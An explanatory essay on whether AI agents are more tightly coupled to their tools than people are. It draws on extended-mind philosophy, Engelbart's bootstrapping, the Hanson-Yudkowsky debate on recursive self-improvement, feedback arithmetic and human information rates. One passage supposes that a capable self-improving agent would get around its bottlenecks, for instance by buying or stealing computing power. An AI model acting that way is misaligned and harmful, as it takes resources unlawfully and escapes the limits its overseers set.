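# Direct machine access to code and tools: are AI systems more tightly coupled to their tools than people are?

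## What does it mean to be tightly coupled to a tool?

People use tools through their senses and muscles, by looking at a screen, pressing keys or swinging a handle. An AI system that writes software can also read the source code of the programs it works with, change it and run the new version immediately. Some people who think about the future of AI argue that this ties an AI system to its tools more closely than any person is tied to theirs, so closely that improving the tools would be something like improving its own mind. Sceptics reply that today's systems use tools much as a person at a keyboard does. Both sides need to explain what makes a tie close, which philosophers of mind were debating well before any AI system could write a useful program.

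Suppose a program that searches a folder of several thousand documents takes eight seconds per search because it opens every document each time. A programmer who uses it every day decides to fix it. She opens the source code, sees perhaps fifty lines at a time, and scrolls to the part that opens the files, keeping a rough picture of the rest in her head. She realises that the program could build an index once and look words up there. She types thirty lines, runs the program, reads an error message, corrects a misspelt name and runs it again. The search now takes a tenth of a second. She spent most of the afternoon reading and thinking, little of it typing, and almost none of it waiting for the machine. Over the next few weeks she starts to search more often, for smaller things, and stops noticing that she does it.

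An AI system doing the same job is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. What the model computes depends on its weights, numbers that are set in training and don't change in ordinary use. It handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and its context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the context window as the model's working memory and the weights as the store of its long-term knowledge, which only further training can change.

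A model cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, does that. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, counts everything except the model as harness and defines an agent as the two together. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what input the model receives, which tools it may call and how the results come back. In the search job, the harness puts the user's request into the context window. The model then writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that makes the harness run a program and return the result. The contents of the file arrive all at once, with no scrolling. The model writes the new lines in another tool call. The harness runs the program, the error message comes back as more text, and the cycle repeats until the search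 is fast.

The agent may well finish sooner than the programmer, but its weights do not change during the session. The faster program is still on the disk, and the agent can run it tomorrow, but the model has formed no habit of using it. Unless the harness puts a note about the program into the next session's context window, the model starts that session with no record of having written it.

### Five measures of coupling

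Coupling is how closely a user and a tool are joined, and the two versions of the job differ in several kinds of closeness. Bandwidth is the amount of information that passes between user and tool in a given time. Delay is the wait between acting and seeing the result. A user may also be more or less able to inspect the tool, to find out how it works inside, and to change it. The last measure, the ability to absorb the tool, is the hardest to define. A user has absorbed a tool when practice has reshaped their thinking around it, so that they no longer think about the tool when using it.

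Rough scores for five cases, which are judgements and not measurements:

| | Bandwidth | Delay | Inspect | Change | Absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | High: constant feel through the hand | Almost none | Full | Slight: a new handle, say | High, after practice |
| Spreadsheet | Modest: screen and keys | Usually under a second | The formulas, but not the program | The formulas, but not the program | Partial, by habit |
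| Programmer's own script | Modest: screen and keys | Often seconds | Full | Full | Partial, by habit |
| Agent's harness | Text only, but many pages at a time | Often seconds | Full, if the agent can open the harness's files | Full, on the same condition | Little: use leaves the weights alone |
| Part of the brain, such as the visual cortex | Very high | Thousandths of a second | Almost none | Slow, through practice | Complete |

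The bottom two rows are close to opposites. People cannot read their own visual cortex or rewrite it overnight, yet it is an integral part of their thinking. An agent might read and rewrite every line of its harness without any of it becoming part of the agent's own thinking. Calling an AI system "tightly coupled" to its tools therefore means little unless the writer specifies the measure.

The harness is also awkward to call a tool, since it is part of the agent. If the agent edits the part of the harness that chooses which files to show the model, it changes what the model sees at every later step. Whether the agent has then altered its own mind depends on whether "the agent" means the model or the whole system. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that studies differ on which they mean, and that an ability missing from a bare model can appear when the model runs in a harness.

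### When does a notebook count as memory?

The best-known version of the idea that a tool might be part of a mind comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with the button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that this button-pressing is a piece of thinking, even though it takes place on a screen. Their rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process in the world counts as thinking if it would count as thinking when done in the head.

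Their other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it. They base this on three features of how he uses the notebook: he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically trusts what he finds there. They are less confident about a fourth feature, that he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

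In Clark and Chalmers's argument, bandwidth matters only up to a point. Inga's link to her memory has far more bandwidth than Otto's link to his notebook, but they compare her with Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Lucy is slower than Inga, but she still knows where the museum is. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say so only if she had to struggle for the information and often failed. Otto can also read through his notebook and correct it, which Inga cannot do with her memory, but their argument does not depend on this difference.

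*Re-Inventing Ourselves* (Clark, 2007) defines an interface as a point of contact between two parts that someone could detach and replace, with reliable and well-defined traffic across it. Computers in a very fast network exchange enormous amounts of data but remain separate machines, because anyone can unplug one and plug in another. More bandwidth alone therefore does not make a tool part of its user, which requires what Clark calls incorporation.

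His evidence comes mostly from animals. Researchers recorded from neurons in macaques' brains while the monkeys learned to pull in food with a rake. After five minutes of raking, some neurons that had responded to things seen near the hand responded to things anywhere along the rake. Merely holding the rake did not produce this change. In another experiment, a monkey with 320 electrodes in its brain had learned to move a cursor by neural activity alone. When the experimenters added a robot arm to the loop, with delays of 60 to 90 milliseconds, the monkey's performance collapsed. It recovered after two days of practice, and by then the responses of its neurons had shifted to fit the arm.

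Clark contrasts this with an imaginary being that never adapts this way. It represents the length and powers of each tool and works out every time what it can reach. Even if it were quick enough to match a human expert, Clark would say that it uses its tools but does not incorporate them. A present-day AI agent looks much like this being. Its context window contains a description of each tool, from which the model works out what to do, although training has presumably already fitted its weights to the most common tools.

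Clark admits that the story is "murkier by far" for thinking than for reaching, since nobody knows quite which change in the brain to look for. He suggests that a person has incorporated a source of information once their problem-solving routines take its availability for granted. People copying a pattern of coloured blocks, for instance, glance at the original both before and after picking up a block, apparently because they store only the colour or only the position each time and rely on the pattern still being there. By contrast, *Supersizing the mind* describes a user struggling with unfamiliar software, who faces the program as one more problem and cannot yet work through it on the problem they care about.

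Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turned Otto's conditions into an engineering test for AI agents, with delay as the main measure. One reasoning step of a language model takes about a second. A memory store that runs inside the agent's own process answers in about 100 microseconds, and a store across a network in about 110 milliseconds. If memory may use up at most a share β of the total time, the number of lookups the agent can afford at each step is

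n = β/(1 − β) × r/c,

where r is the time for one reasoning step and c the time for one lookup. With β at a tenth and r at one second, a fully local store affords about 950 lookups per step. A networked one, counting the time to convert the query into a searchable form, affords about a third of a lookup, so the agent has to ration.

Khan and Lipizzi also tested whether this affects behaviour. Before each new action, a small program checked the agent's past actions to prevent repeats. They fixed the time allowed for memory and varied only the speed of the store. Repeated actions rose from 0 out of 12 with the local store to 7.2 out of 12 at a delay of 110 milliseconds, but no lookup could finish within the allowance at that delay, so the design largely guaranteed the result. Their observation from a different task is more informative. Agents with a very fast store wrote up to 17 items into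 it but read from it exactly once per run, so fast access had not made them rely on it. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that speed makes it possible for a store to serve as working memory, but whether it does depends on the loop around the model.

### The pencil and the mathematician

Some philosophers deny that coupling, however tight, is enough to make a tool part of a mind. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to the mathematician. The joke illustrates what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two are causally connected. The neurons that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa argue that to know whether a notebook is part of a mind, we need a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of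 what makes a process thinking. They propose that thinking involves states with a meaning of their own, whereas the words in Otto's notebook have meaning only by convention. They concede that psychology has no settled theory on the point.

Clark replies that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, yet nobody concludes that it plays no part in the monkey's thinking. So a pencil or a notebook could play a part in a person's thinking even though it can't think by itself. For Clark, what counts is whether the coupling puts information in the right position for use in solving a problem, not merely whether the coupling exists. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a thinker needs some states with a meaning of their own, but he denies that every part of the thinker must have them.

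Aizawa was not persuaded, and argued in the blog post *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010) that coupling might show which things belong to a system but not what they do there. For example, knowing that a monitor belongs to a computer doesn't tell us whether the monitor computes. In *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Piredda (2017) urges Clark's side to say without apology that, given some minimal idea of what thinking is, coupling is the best guide to where a thinking system ends.

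On Clark's view, a database attached to an AI does not automatically count as part of its mind. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, gave an OpenAI model a store of 58 of Clark's own publications, nearly a million words. For each question, a separate app found the passages closest in meaning and pasted them into the model's prompt. Although the answers clearly depended on the store, the three philosophers concluded that the system did not qualify as an extended system.

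Much of this debate doesn't need to be settled for machines that might improve themselves, because a faster search program helps an agent whether or not the search counts as thought. Aizawa's monitor example is still a useful warning. A better monitor doesn't make a computer compute faster, and an agent could likewise rewrite its tools many times without changing the model that does the reasoning. Clark's reply suggests looking at how a changed tool affects the agent's next attempt to solve a problem, including the problem of making a better tool. On which of the five measures do AI systems differ from people, and does the difference help them improve themselves?

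## Why might direct access turn better tools into a better mind?

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later became famous for inventing the computer mouse, proposed a research programme based on using better tools to build still better tools. More than forty years later, his programme became a test case in an argument about whether an AI system could do the same thing much faster.

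### Engelbart's bootstraps

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) starts from the fact that people act on the world only through limited motor channels and learn about it only through limited senses, with conscious and unconscious mental processing in between. People can still manage complicated problems because their culture gives them physical artifacts, language, methods and training, which together break large problems into steps small enough for a human mind. Engelbart thought intelligence was unlikely to be what held people back. He wanted to redesign these aids, starting with a computer and a screen that would serve one user minute by minute.

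One of Engelbart's examples is an imaginary writing machine, an electric typewriter with a pencil-shaped reader attached. The user passes the reader over a line of old text and the machine types it out again. This saves typing, but Engelbart was more interested in how it would change the writer's work. A writer who can easily rearrange a draft can put down her thoughts in any order and sort them out later. She can then handle more complicated trains of thought, keep files that used to be too much trouble, and adopt new ways of working that depend on those files. Engelbart expected small changes in a person's basic abilities to make new higher-level abilities possible, and those in turn to make further changes in the basic ones worth the effort.

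Engelbart recommended giving the new system to computer programmers first, partly because a program either works or it doesn't, so it would be fairly easy to tell whether they had improved. The more important reason was that the researchers building the system were programmers themselves. He suggested giving four to six people the job of becoming better at programming, and having them practise whatever kind of programming their research needed. Each improvement would then speed up the work on the next one. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan, and he advised going for the quickest gains first and building them roughly, so that they could help with the harder ones. Later, one group would keep lifting itself "by the bootstraps" while a second group passed the results on to everyone else.

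### The UberTool question

Engelbart got his team, and in 1968 they demonstrated a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

The economist Robin Hanson raised the case again in 2008, in a long blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI system improving itself extremely fast.) Hanson imagined a company, UberTool Corp., that has found a promising set of tools, each of which can be used to improve others in the set. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself and use them only to help its own tool developers, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an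 investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that favourable spells of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had caused a large, lasting change in the growth rate of the world economy.

Engelbart was the nearest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew of. He understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools were unusually useful for improving one another, had a detailed and largely correct idea of what they would look like, and ran a skilled team for years. Yet the tools did not seem to make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers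 and users. Hanson then asked why anyone who wouldn't expect UberTool to rapidly improve itself and take over the world should expect it of a small team of AI minds.

### What the mouse couldn't reach

After reading some of Engelbart's 1962 report, Yudkowsky replied in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He mainly argues that Engelbart overrated the visible part of thinking. People can observe themselves choosing words and moving symbols about, but not the brain processes that come up with a good sentence or argument, so they tend to underestimate how much those processes contribute.

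Yudkowsky illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose Engelbart expects easy cutting and pasting to make a writer 20% more productive, but has overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. The tool then helps with only a tenth as much of the work as he expected, so the gain is 2%. In an earlier post, *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky had put a computer user's advantage on various sorts of problems at 10%. Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only the improvement that people can reinvest in better tools for making better tools. Someone with a computer is far more productive at certain calculations, but that may do little for their ability to invent the next computer.

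He compared Engelbart's tools to an optimising compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run and makes the resulting program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, its makers can run it on its own source code. It might come out 50% faster, but this only happens once, because the faster compiler is no better at finding ways to speed programs up.

This has little to do with how quickly information passes between the user and the computer. Yudkowsky doubted that anything a person could see on a screen or do with their hands would turn an average user into an Engelbart, and thought that would probably require rewiring the brain directly. On the five measures of coupling, a user with a perfect mouse would have high bandwidth and no delay but still couldn't inspect or change the machinery that does most of their thinking.

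### An AI that rewrites its own memory

Yudkowsky set out the positive half of his case a few days later, in a post called "Recursive Self-Improvement". It depends on sorting the causes of any achievement into five levels. When an engineer builds a bridge, the bridge belongs to the object level, the level of particular problems. She designs it using knowledge, such as how gravity works. People acquired that knowledge using metaknowledge, which consists of discoveries about how to make discoveries, such as the scientific method and mathematics. All of this runs on the cognitive level, the engineer's neural circuitry, which does an enormous amount of work she can't observe. The metacognitive level is whatever built that circuitry, which in her case was natural selection.

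People have been improving the lower three levels for thousands of years. In Yudkowsky's account, the cognitive level has stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand years, and natural selection works far too slowly to matter over that period.

Suppose someone asks a sufficiently advanced AI to write a chess program. The AI does much what a human programmer would do, applying its knowledge and methods to an object-level problem. Then they ask it for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories, where X is the algorithm that the AI's own memory uses. If the AI finds one, it can replace X and remember better from then on, including when it works on its next improvement. The object-level result has then become a change at the cognitive level, and the AI has done for itself what natural selection did for human brains. A neuroscientist who found a better way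 for brains to store memories could not install it in her own brain.

Direct access can turn better tools into a better mind only if the AI can reach the machinery of its own thinking and is clever enough to improve it. EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, had the access but was not clever enough. It worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. For example, it started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. It won the championship of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But as Yudkowsky recounts in *Recursion, Magic*, its improvements to itself did not lead to enough further improvements, and its progress stalled even though Lenat stepped in to help. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight, since EURISKO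 changed itself either blindly or by simple procedures.

Sotala (2012) makes a more careful case for access in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. A digital mind with access to its source code may be able to change how it thinks, provided it understands its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. Its designers could make that easier by giving it a readable architecture, and it might even read its own design documents. This may be harder for an upload, a hypothetical copy of a human brain in software, because someone could have every detail of a brain on disk without knowing how it works.

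Sotala also suggests that a digital mind could make progress with less understanding by creating thousands or even millions of copies, trying a different change on each, testing them over a long period, and deleting those that did no better. Some changes might do harm that shows up only later, but long testing would catch part of it. He thinks a mind could also build new parts for particular jobs, and that improving a part that builds other parts would have a disproportionate effect.

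Sotala cites a production planning benchmark to show how much room there can be for better algorithms. Performance on it improved about 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware accounting for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. But the benchmark is one well-defined mathematical problem that human experts were working on, so it is weak evidence that the algorithms behind general thinking have as much room for improvement.

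### The argument in five premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Sotala sets the argument out as a numbered list, but put together it runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system can reach its tools without the limits that senses and muscles place on people.
2. It can understand the code that its tools consist of.
3. It can change that code and use the changed version.
4. Much of its thinking, including the thinking that goes into improving tools, runs through the tools it can change.
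5. The gains from each change feed the next one, by enough to keep the process going.

If all five hold, improving its tools makes an AI system better at improving them, which is something like a mind improving itself.

The premise about senses and muscles is probably the one the argument needs least. An AI that had to type its changes at human speed could still install a better memory algorithm, only more slowly. That premise matters more to Engelbart, who thought people had a lot to gain from a better connection to their tools. The premise about understanding code is Sotala's condition that a mind must know which changes are sensible. Yudkowsky suspects that people lack something like a sense for code, and write it as a person without a visual cortex might paint. An agent whose harness lets it edit the harness's own files already seems to satisfy the premise about changing code, at least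 for those files.

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart went wrong at the fourth premise, since the mouse left the hard part of invention unchanged. Aizawa's computer monitor is the same kind of case. The compiler and EURISKO are relevant to the fifth premise, since both programs successfully changed themselves and then stopped improving.

### How large a gain, and how long does it last?

The fourth premise has a simple arithmetic behind it. Let f be the reachable share, the fraction of the work of improving a system that a better tool can speed up, and let g be the number of times faster the tool makes that part. Then the whole job goes faster by

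speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/g).

This is Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes in its original setting, where it gives the speed-up from running a program on many processors when only part of it can be split among them. If a tool doubles the speed of the work it is used for, and it is used for 10 hours of a 100-hour job, those 10 hours become 5, the job takes 95 hours, and the speed-up is 1.05. If it is used for 90 of the hours, the job takes 55 hours and the speed-up is 1.82.

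| Reachable share f | g = 2 | g = 10 | Unlimited g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

If a tool can reach only a tenth of the work, even an infinitely fast one makes the whole job just 1.11 times as fast. If it can reach nine tenths, the limit is 10 times. The formula also roughly reproduces Yudkowsky's figures for Engelbart. A writing tool that eliminates typing makes the writer 20% faster if typing took up a sixth of the work, but only 1.7% faster if it took up a sixtieth.

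The fifth premise needs another number, the feedback factor k, which measures how much further improvement each unit of improvement brings about. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrows it from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. If an initial gain is a, the next round adds k times a, the round after that adds k² times a, and so on. When k is below 1 the sum settles at

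total gain = a + ak + ak² + … = a / (1 − k).

*Recursion, Magic* describes a hypothetical compiler that knows of more optimisations than it has time to try. Once it is 20% faster, it can try more of them in the same time and so become faster still. Let k be the ratio of each gain to the one before. If k is 0.2, the total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never passes 25%. With the same initial gain, the total would be 40% if k were 0.5 and 200% if k were 0.9. At 1 or above there is no limit. The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down.

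The number k depends on f, the reachable share. If a tool gets 1% faster, the whole work of improvement gets about f% faster, which is 0.1% if f is a tenth. Suppose that each 1% of extra speed in the work then improves the tool by a further r%. Then k is roughly f times r. If f is a tenth, r has to be above 10 before the process can sustain itself, but if f is nine tenths, r only has to be above about 1.1. So it matters a lot whether the tools do most of the thinking or only a little of it.

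As the tool gets faster, the part of the job it can speed up also becomes a smaller share of the time that remains. If the tool becomes ten times faster, the 100-hour job with 90 reachable hours takes 19 hours, of which 10 are out of the tool's reach. Doubling the tool's speed again cuts the total to 14.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.31, compared with 1.82 for the first doubling. So if f is fixed at the start, k falls as the tool gets better, and the process eventually dies down unless r keeps rising to make up for it. To keep feeding on itself, the process has to extend its reach into the remaining hours. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a fast takeoff has to absorb as many as possible of the processes that drive it.

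This model is simplified. It treats improvement as a single quantity, although a tool may also make possible what nobody could do before at any speed. It leaves out how long each round takes and assumes that k is the same in every round, although good ideas may run out. Yudkowsky himself doubts that equations of this kind can describe a self-improving AI. They do show that someone who agrees with him about access can still expect a modest outcome if they think f or r is small.

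### Hasn't humanity been doing this all along?

Many people reply that the loop is not new. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post on recursion and magic, Hanson observed that many important innovations have widened the range of things people can deliberately change, and that each addition makes the others easier to improve. He asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. When the post on the five levels appeared, he added that almost any new thing can be described as either unprecedented or another example of something familiar, depending on which abstractions one picks. Growth has opened new channels for growth before, and Hanson's question was how similar those occasions were to an AI changing its own architecture.

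The science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses cognitive tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, in his *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). In a passage reproduced in Choe Lab's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?* (2021), he says that people today are no more intelligent than their ancestors but have more of these tools, which help them invent still more powerful ones. Chiang argues that this is how recursive self-improvement happens, and that it takes place across human civilisation as a whole rather than through any individual alone.

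The software engineer Ramez Naam had made a similar point about companies in 2010, which Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and faster chips give it faster computers for designing the next ones. This direct loop has run for decades, but Intel's growth has slowed as the company has become larger. Naam explains this by negative feedback that sets in alongside the positive feedback. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, the world would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware and energy production.

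Someone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers about Otto's notebook perhaps has another reason to side with Hanson. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, then adding an index to it improves his memory, and he can do that without access to his neurons.

Yudkowsky would put bookkeeping and coordinates at the level of metaknowledge. He agrees with Chiang that human brains have stayed much the same, but draws the opposite lesson. Since the invention of agriculture, people have made progress without being able to use it to make their brains bigger, faster or better organised, so nobody knows what happens when a thinker can. He thinks extrapolating from human history to an AI that rewrites its own algorithms is like applying the law that relates a gas's temperature to its compression after the gas has become a black hole. He compares ordinary progress to a bond whose owner spends the interest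 every year, so the total received grows linearly. If the owner bought more bonds with the interest, the total would grow exponentially.

This seems to be a good reason not to rely on past growth rates, but it gives little reason to expect fast growth. Yudkowsky himself says that a feedback loop may come to almost nothing. The self-modifying programs he could point to in 2008 had all stopped improving, which he attributes to their being far less capable than people. He may well be right, but this explanation also means that no evidence from weak systems could have counted against his view.

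Yudkowsky also argues that such a process should either flatline or explode, because steady progress would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. This is less convincing, because if k starts above 1 while most of the work is within reach, and falls as the unreachable part comes to dominate, growth will surge for a while and level off without any fine tuning. He would presumably reply that a capable system won't leave its bottlenecks alone. Unlike a pile of uranium, which can't push out a neutron-absorbing rod, an intelligent agent looks for a way around an obstacle. It might buy or steal computing power instead of waiting for a new chip factory, though how much that would help depends on the bottleneck.

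Hanson also doubts that access alone helps very much. In a later post he compares minds to cities. Planners can inspect a city and, at some cost, change almost any part of it. Yet nobody expects a grand theory of city design to make a city vastly better overnight, because what makes cities work is mostly getting many interdependent details right. Hanson expects the same of minds. Sotala's copies are a partial answer, since an AI, unlike a city, can be copied many times to see which version does best. But this method is only as good as the tests, and testing a mind's general ability over the long run may be slow and expensive.

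A similar question applies to Chiang's unit of improvement, the civilisation. Yudkowsky concedes that a small group gets most of its progress from outside. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. An AI system that relied on the rest of the world for its chips, data and most of its ideas would be in the same position. He thinks this would change if the system could do more and more of that work itself. A large enough population of copies might amount to a civilisation of its own, in which case Chiang could be right about the unit of improvement and still be wrong about computers.

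Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the phrase "source code". Yudkowsky and Sotala were writing before AI systems built on language models could do useful work as agents, and both imagined a mind whose thinking consists of algorithms that it could read and rewrite. Today's agents are only partly like this. An agent could rewrite the program that searches its notes, which would match Yudkowsky's memory example if taken literally. But that program belongs to the harness, while whatever the model remembers from its training is in the weights, which look nothing like a program that a person wrote. An agent that edits its harness may therefore be improving its cognitive level or only its external tools, and the reachable share depends on which description is closer.

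Engelbart and Yudkowsky also leave open how much the limits of the human body hold people back. Engelbart thought a computer that served its user minute by minute could make people much more effective, so on his view an AI system might already gain a lot from not needing hands and eyes. If Yudkowsky is right that the hard part of the work happens in circuitry that no screen or keyboard can reach, a faster connection would help an AI system rather little.

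## How narrow is the channel between people and their tools?

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed experiments and competition records from most of a century and concluded that people's behaviour, including their use of tools, carries about 10 bits of information per second. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with twenty yes-or-no questions. Twenty good questions can pick out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the first player can apparently choose among about a million things in the few seconds allowed. That is about 20 bits, a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

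### Counting the bits in typing

The general method is to ask how uncertain an observer would be about what a person will do next. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Eight equally likely actions give an entropy of 3 bits. If one of the eight is almost certain, the entropy is close to zero, because an observer learns almost nothing from watching the person act.

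Take an expert typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words per minute. That is 2 words per second, or 10 keystrokes per second at five letters to a word. If each keystroke were a free choice among 26 letters and a space, it would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the typist would be producing nearly 48 bits per second. But written English is very predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated its entropy at only about 1 bit per character, so the typist's rate is

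2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists seem to depend on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when typing random letters. *EntropyTyping Draft*, a psychology manuscript, also reports that the pauses between keystrokes vary with the uncertainty of the letter at each position in a word. Most people type more slowly than the expert. A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, described by The New York Times (2024), found an average of 51 words per minute, or a little over 4 bits per second.

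Zheng and Meister ignore how hard a typist hits each key and whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds, because neither changes the text. Without a task to determine which differences matter, the number of bits would keep growing as the measurements got finer. For example, measuring a toe scratch in microns gives more bits than measuring it in centimetres.

The eye's information rate is calculated differently from a typist's. One cone, a light-sensitive cell used in daytime vision, can signal about 100 distinguishable levels and change about 20 times per second, which gives roughly 270 bits per second. Six million cones together give 1.6 billion bits per second. This figure includes every change in light that a cone could register, even those that don't matter to the task, such as the grain of the paper a typist is reading. The famous ratio of 100 million to one therefore compares what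 the eye could transmit with what a task requires. That makes the ratio a little less mysterious, but it doesn't change the estimate of the typist's speed.

The rates that Zheng and Meister give for other activities depend on similar choices about what to count:

| Activity | What counts as information | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects flashed for half a second | Which of about 1,000 familiar objects | 30–50 |
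| Reading English | Each letter, at 1 bit | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | The sounds, with only some allowance for predictability | 39 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | The order of the 52 cards | 18 |
| English narration | Each letter, at 1 bit | 13 |
| Typing, expert | Each letter, at 1 bit | 10 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game, professional | Each key press, at 1 bit | 10, and about 17 at the peak of a battle |
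| Tetris, top players | Where and which way round each piece lands | 7 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Which of up to ten lamps lit up | 5 |
| Memorising ones and zeros | Each digit | 5 |

Speech appears twice because researchers can count it by sounds or by words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) reports that Bergey and DeDeo also arrived at about 13 bits per second by counting words, which gives the lower speech figure some independent support. The reading figure comes from eye movements. Each glance lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters. The usability specialist Bailey puts the average American adult's reading speed at 250 to 300 words per minute, which would be 21 to 25 bits per second at 1 bit per letter.

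"About 10 bits per second" is a round number for a range of roughly 5 to 50. Zheng and Meister say that many of their estimates are accurate only to within a factor of two. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for the implant company Paradromics, summarises the same evidence as a bottleneck of less than 50 bits per second.

### Are the fingers too slow?

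Zheng and Meister use blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions to test whether slow muscles explain the low rate. Solvers study the cube, then put on a blindfold and turn the faces from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds looking, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and the remaining 7.3 seconds turning, a rate of about 9. If hands were the main limit, looking should take a small fraction of the time that turning takes, but Cherry and other competitors split their time about equally.

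An inspection like this involves memorising as well as seeing, and the memorising might be what slows people down. But the card memorisers in the table took in their deck at 18 bits per second, even though they had to remember it for five minutes, much longer than a cuber does.

Input and output match less closely for text, because people read two to four times as fast as an expert types. Typing probably slows a writer or programmer down, but by much less than the gap between 10 bits and a billion bits per second would suggest.

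In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that cognitive control, which selects what reaches the conscious mind, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how briefly people saw them, then calculated the capacity from the accuracy of the answers, so the estimate does not rely on how fast people moved.

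Zheng and Meister suspect that the limit has to do with thinking about one thing at a time. People who face two tasks at once have to wait before they can perform the second. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all in parallel would be an enormous advantage. This central limit is inferred from behaviour, and its cause is unknown. A realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. Meister suggests in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that the neurons may be there to switch quickly between tasks, as a driver does when glancing from the mirror to the speedometer.

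### What does the number leave out?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a vastly higher rate, but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. His objection matters a lot for swinging a hammer, where much of the skill is in fine adjustments that nobody thinks about, but less for rewriting a search program.

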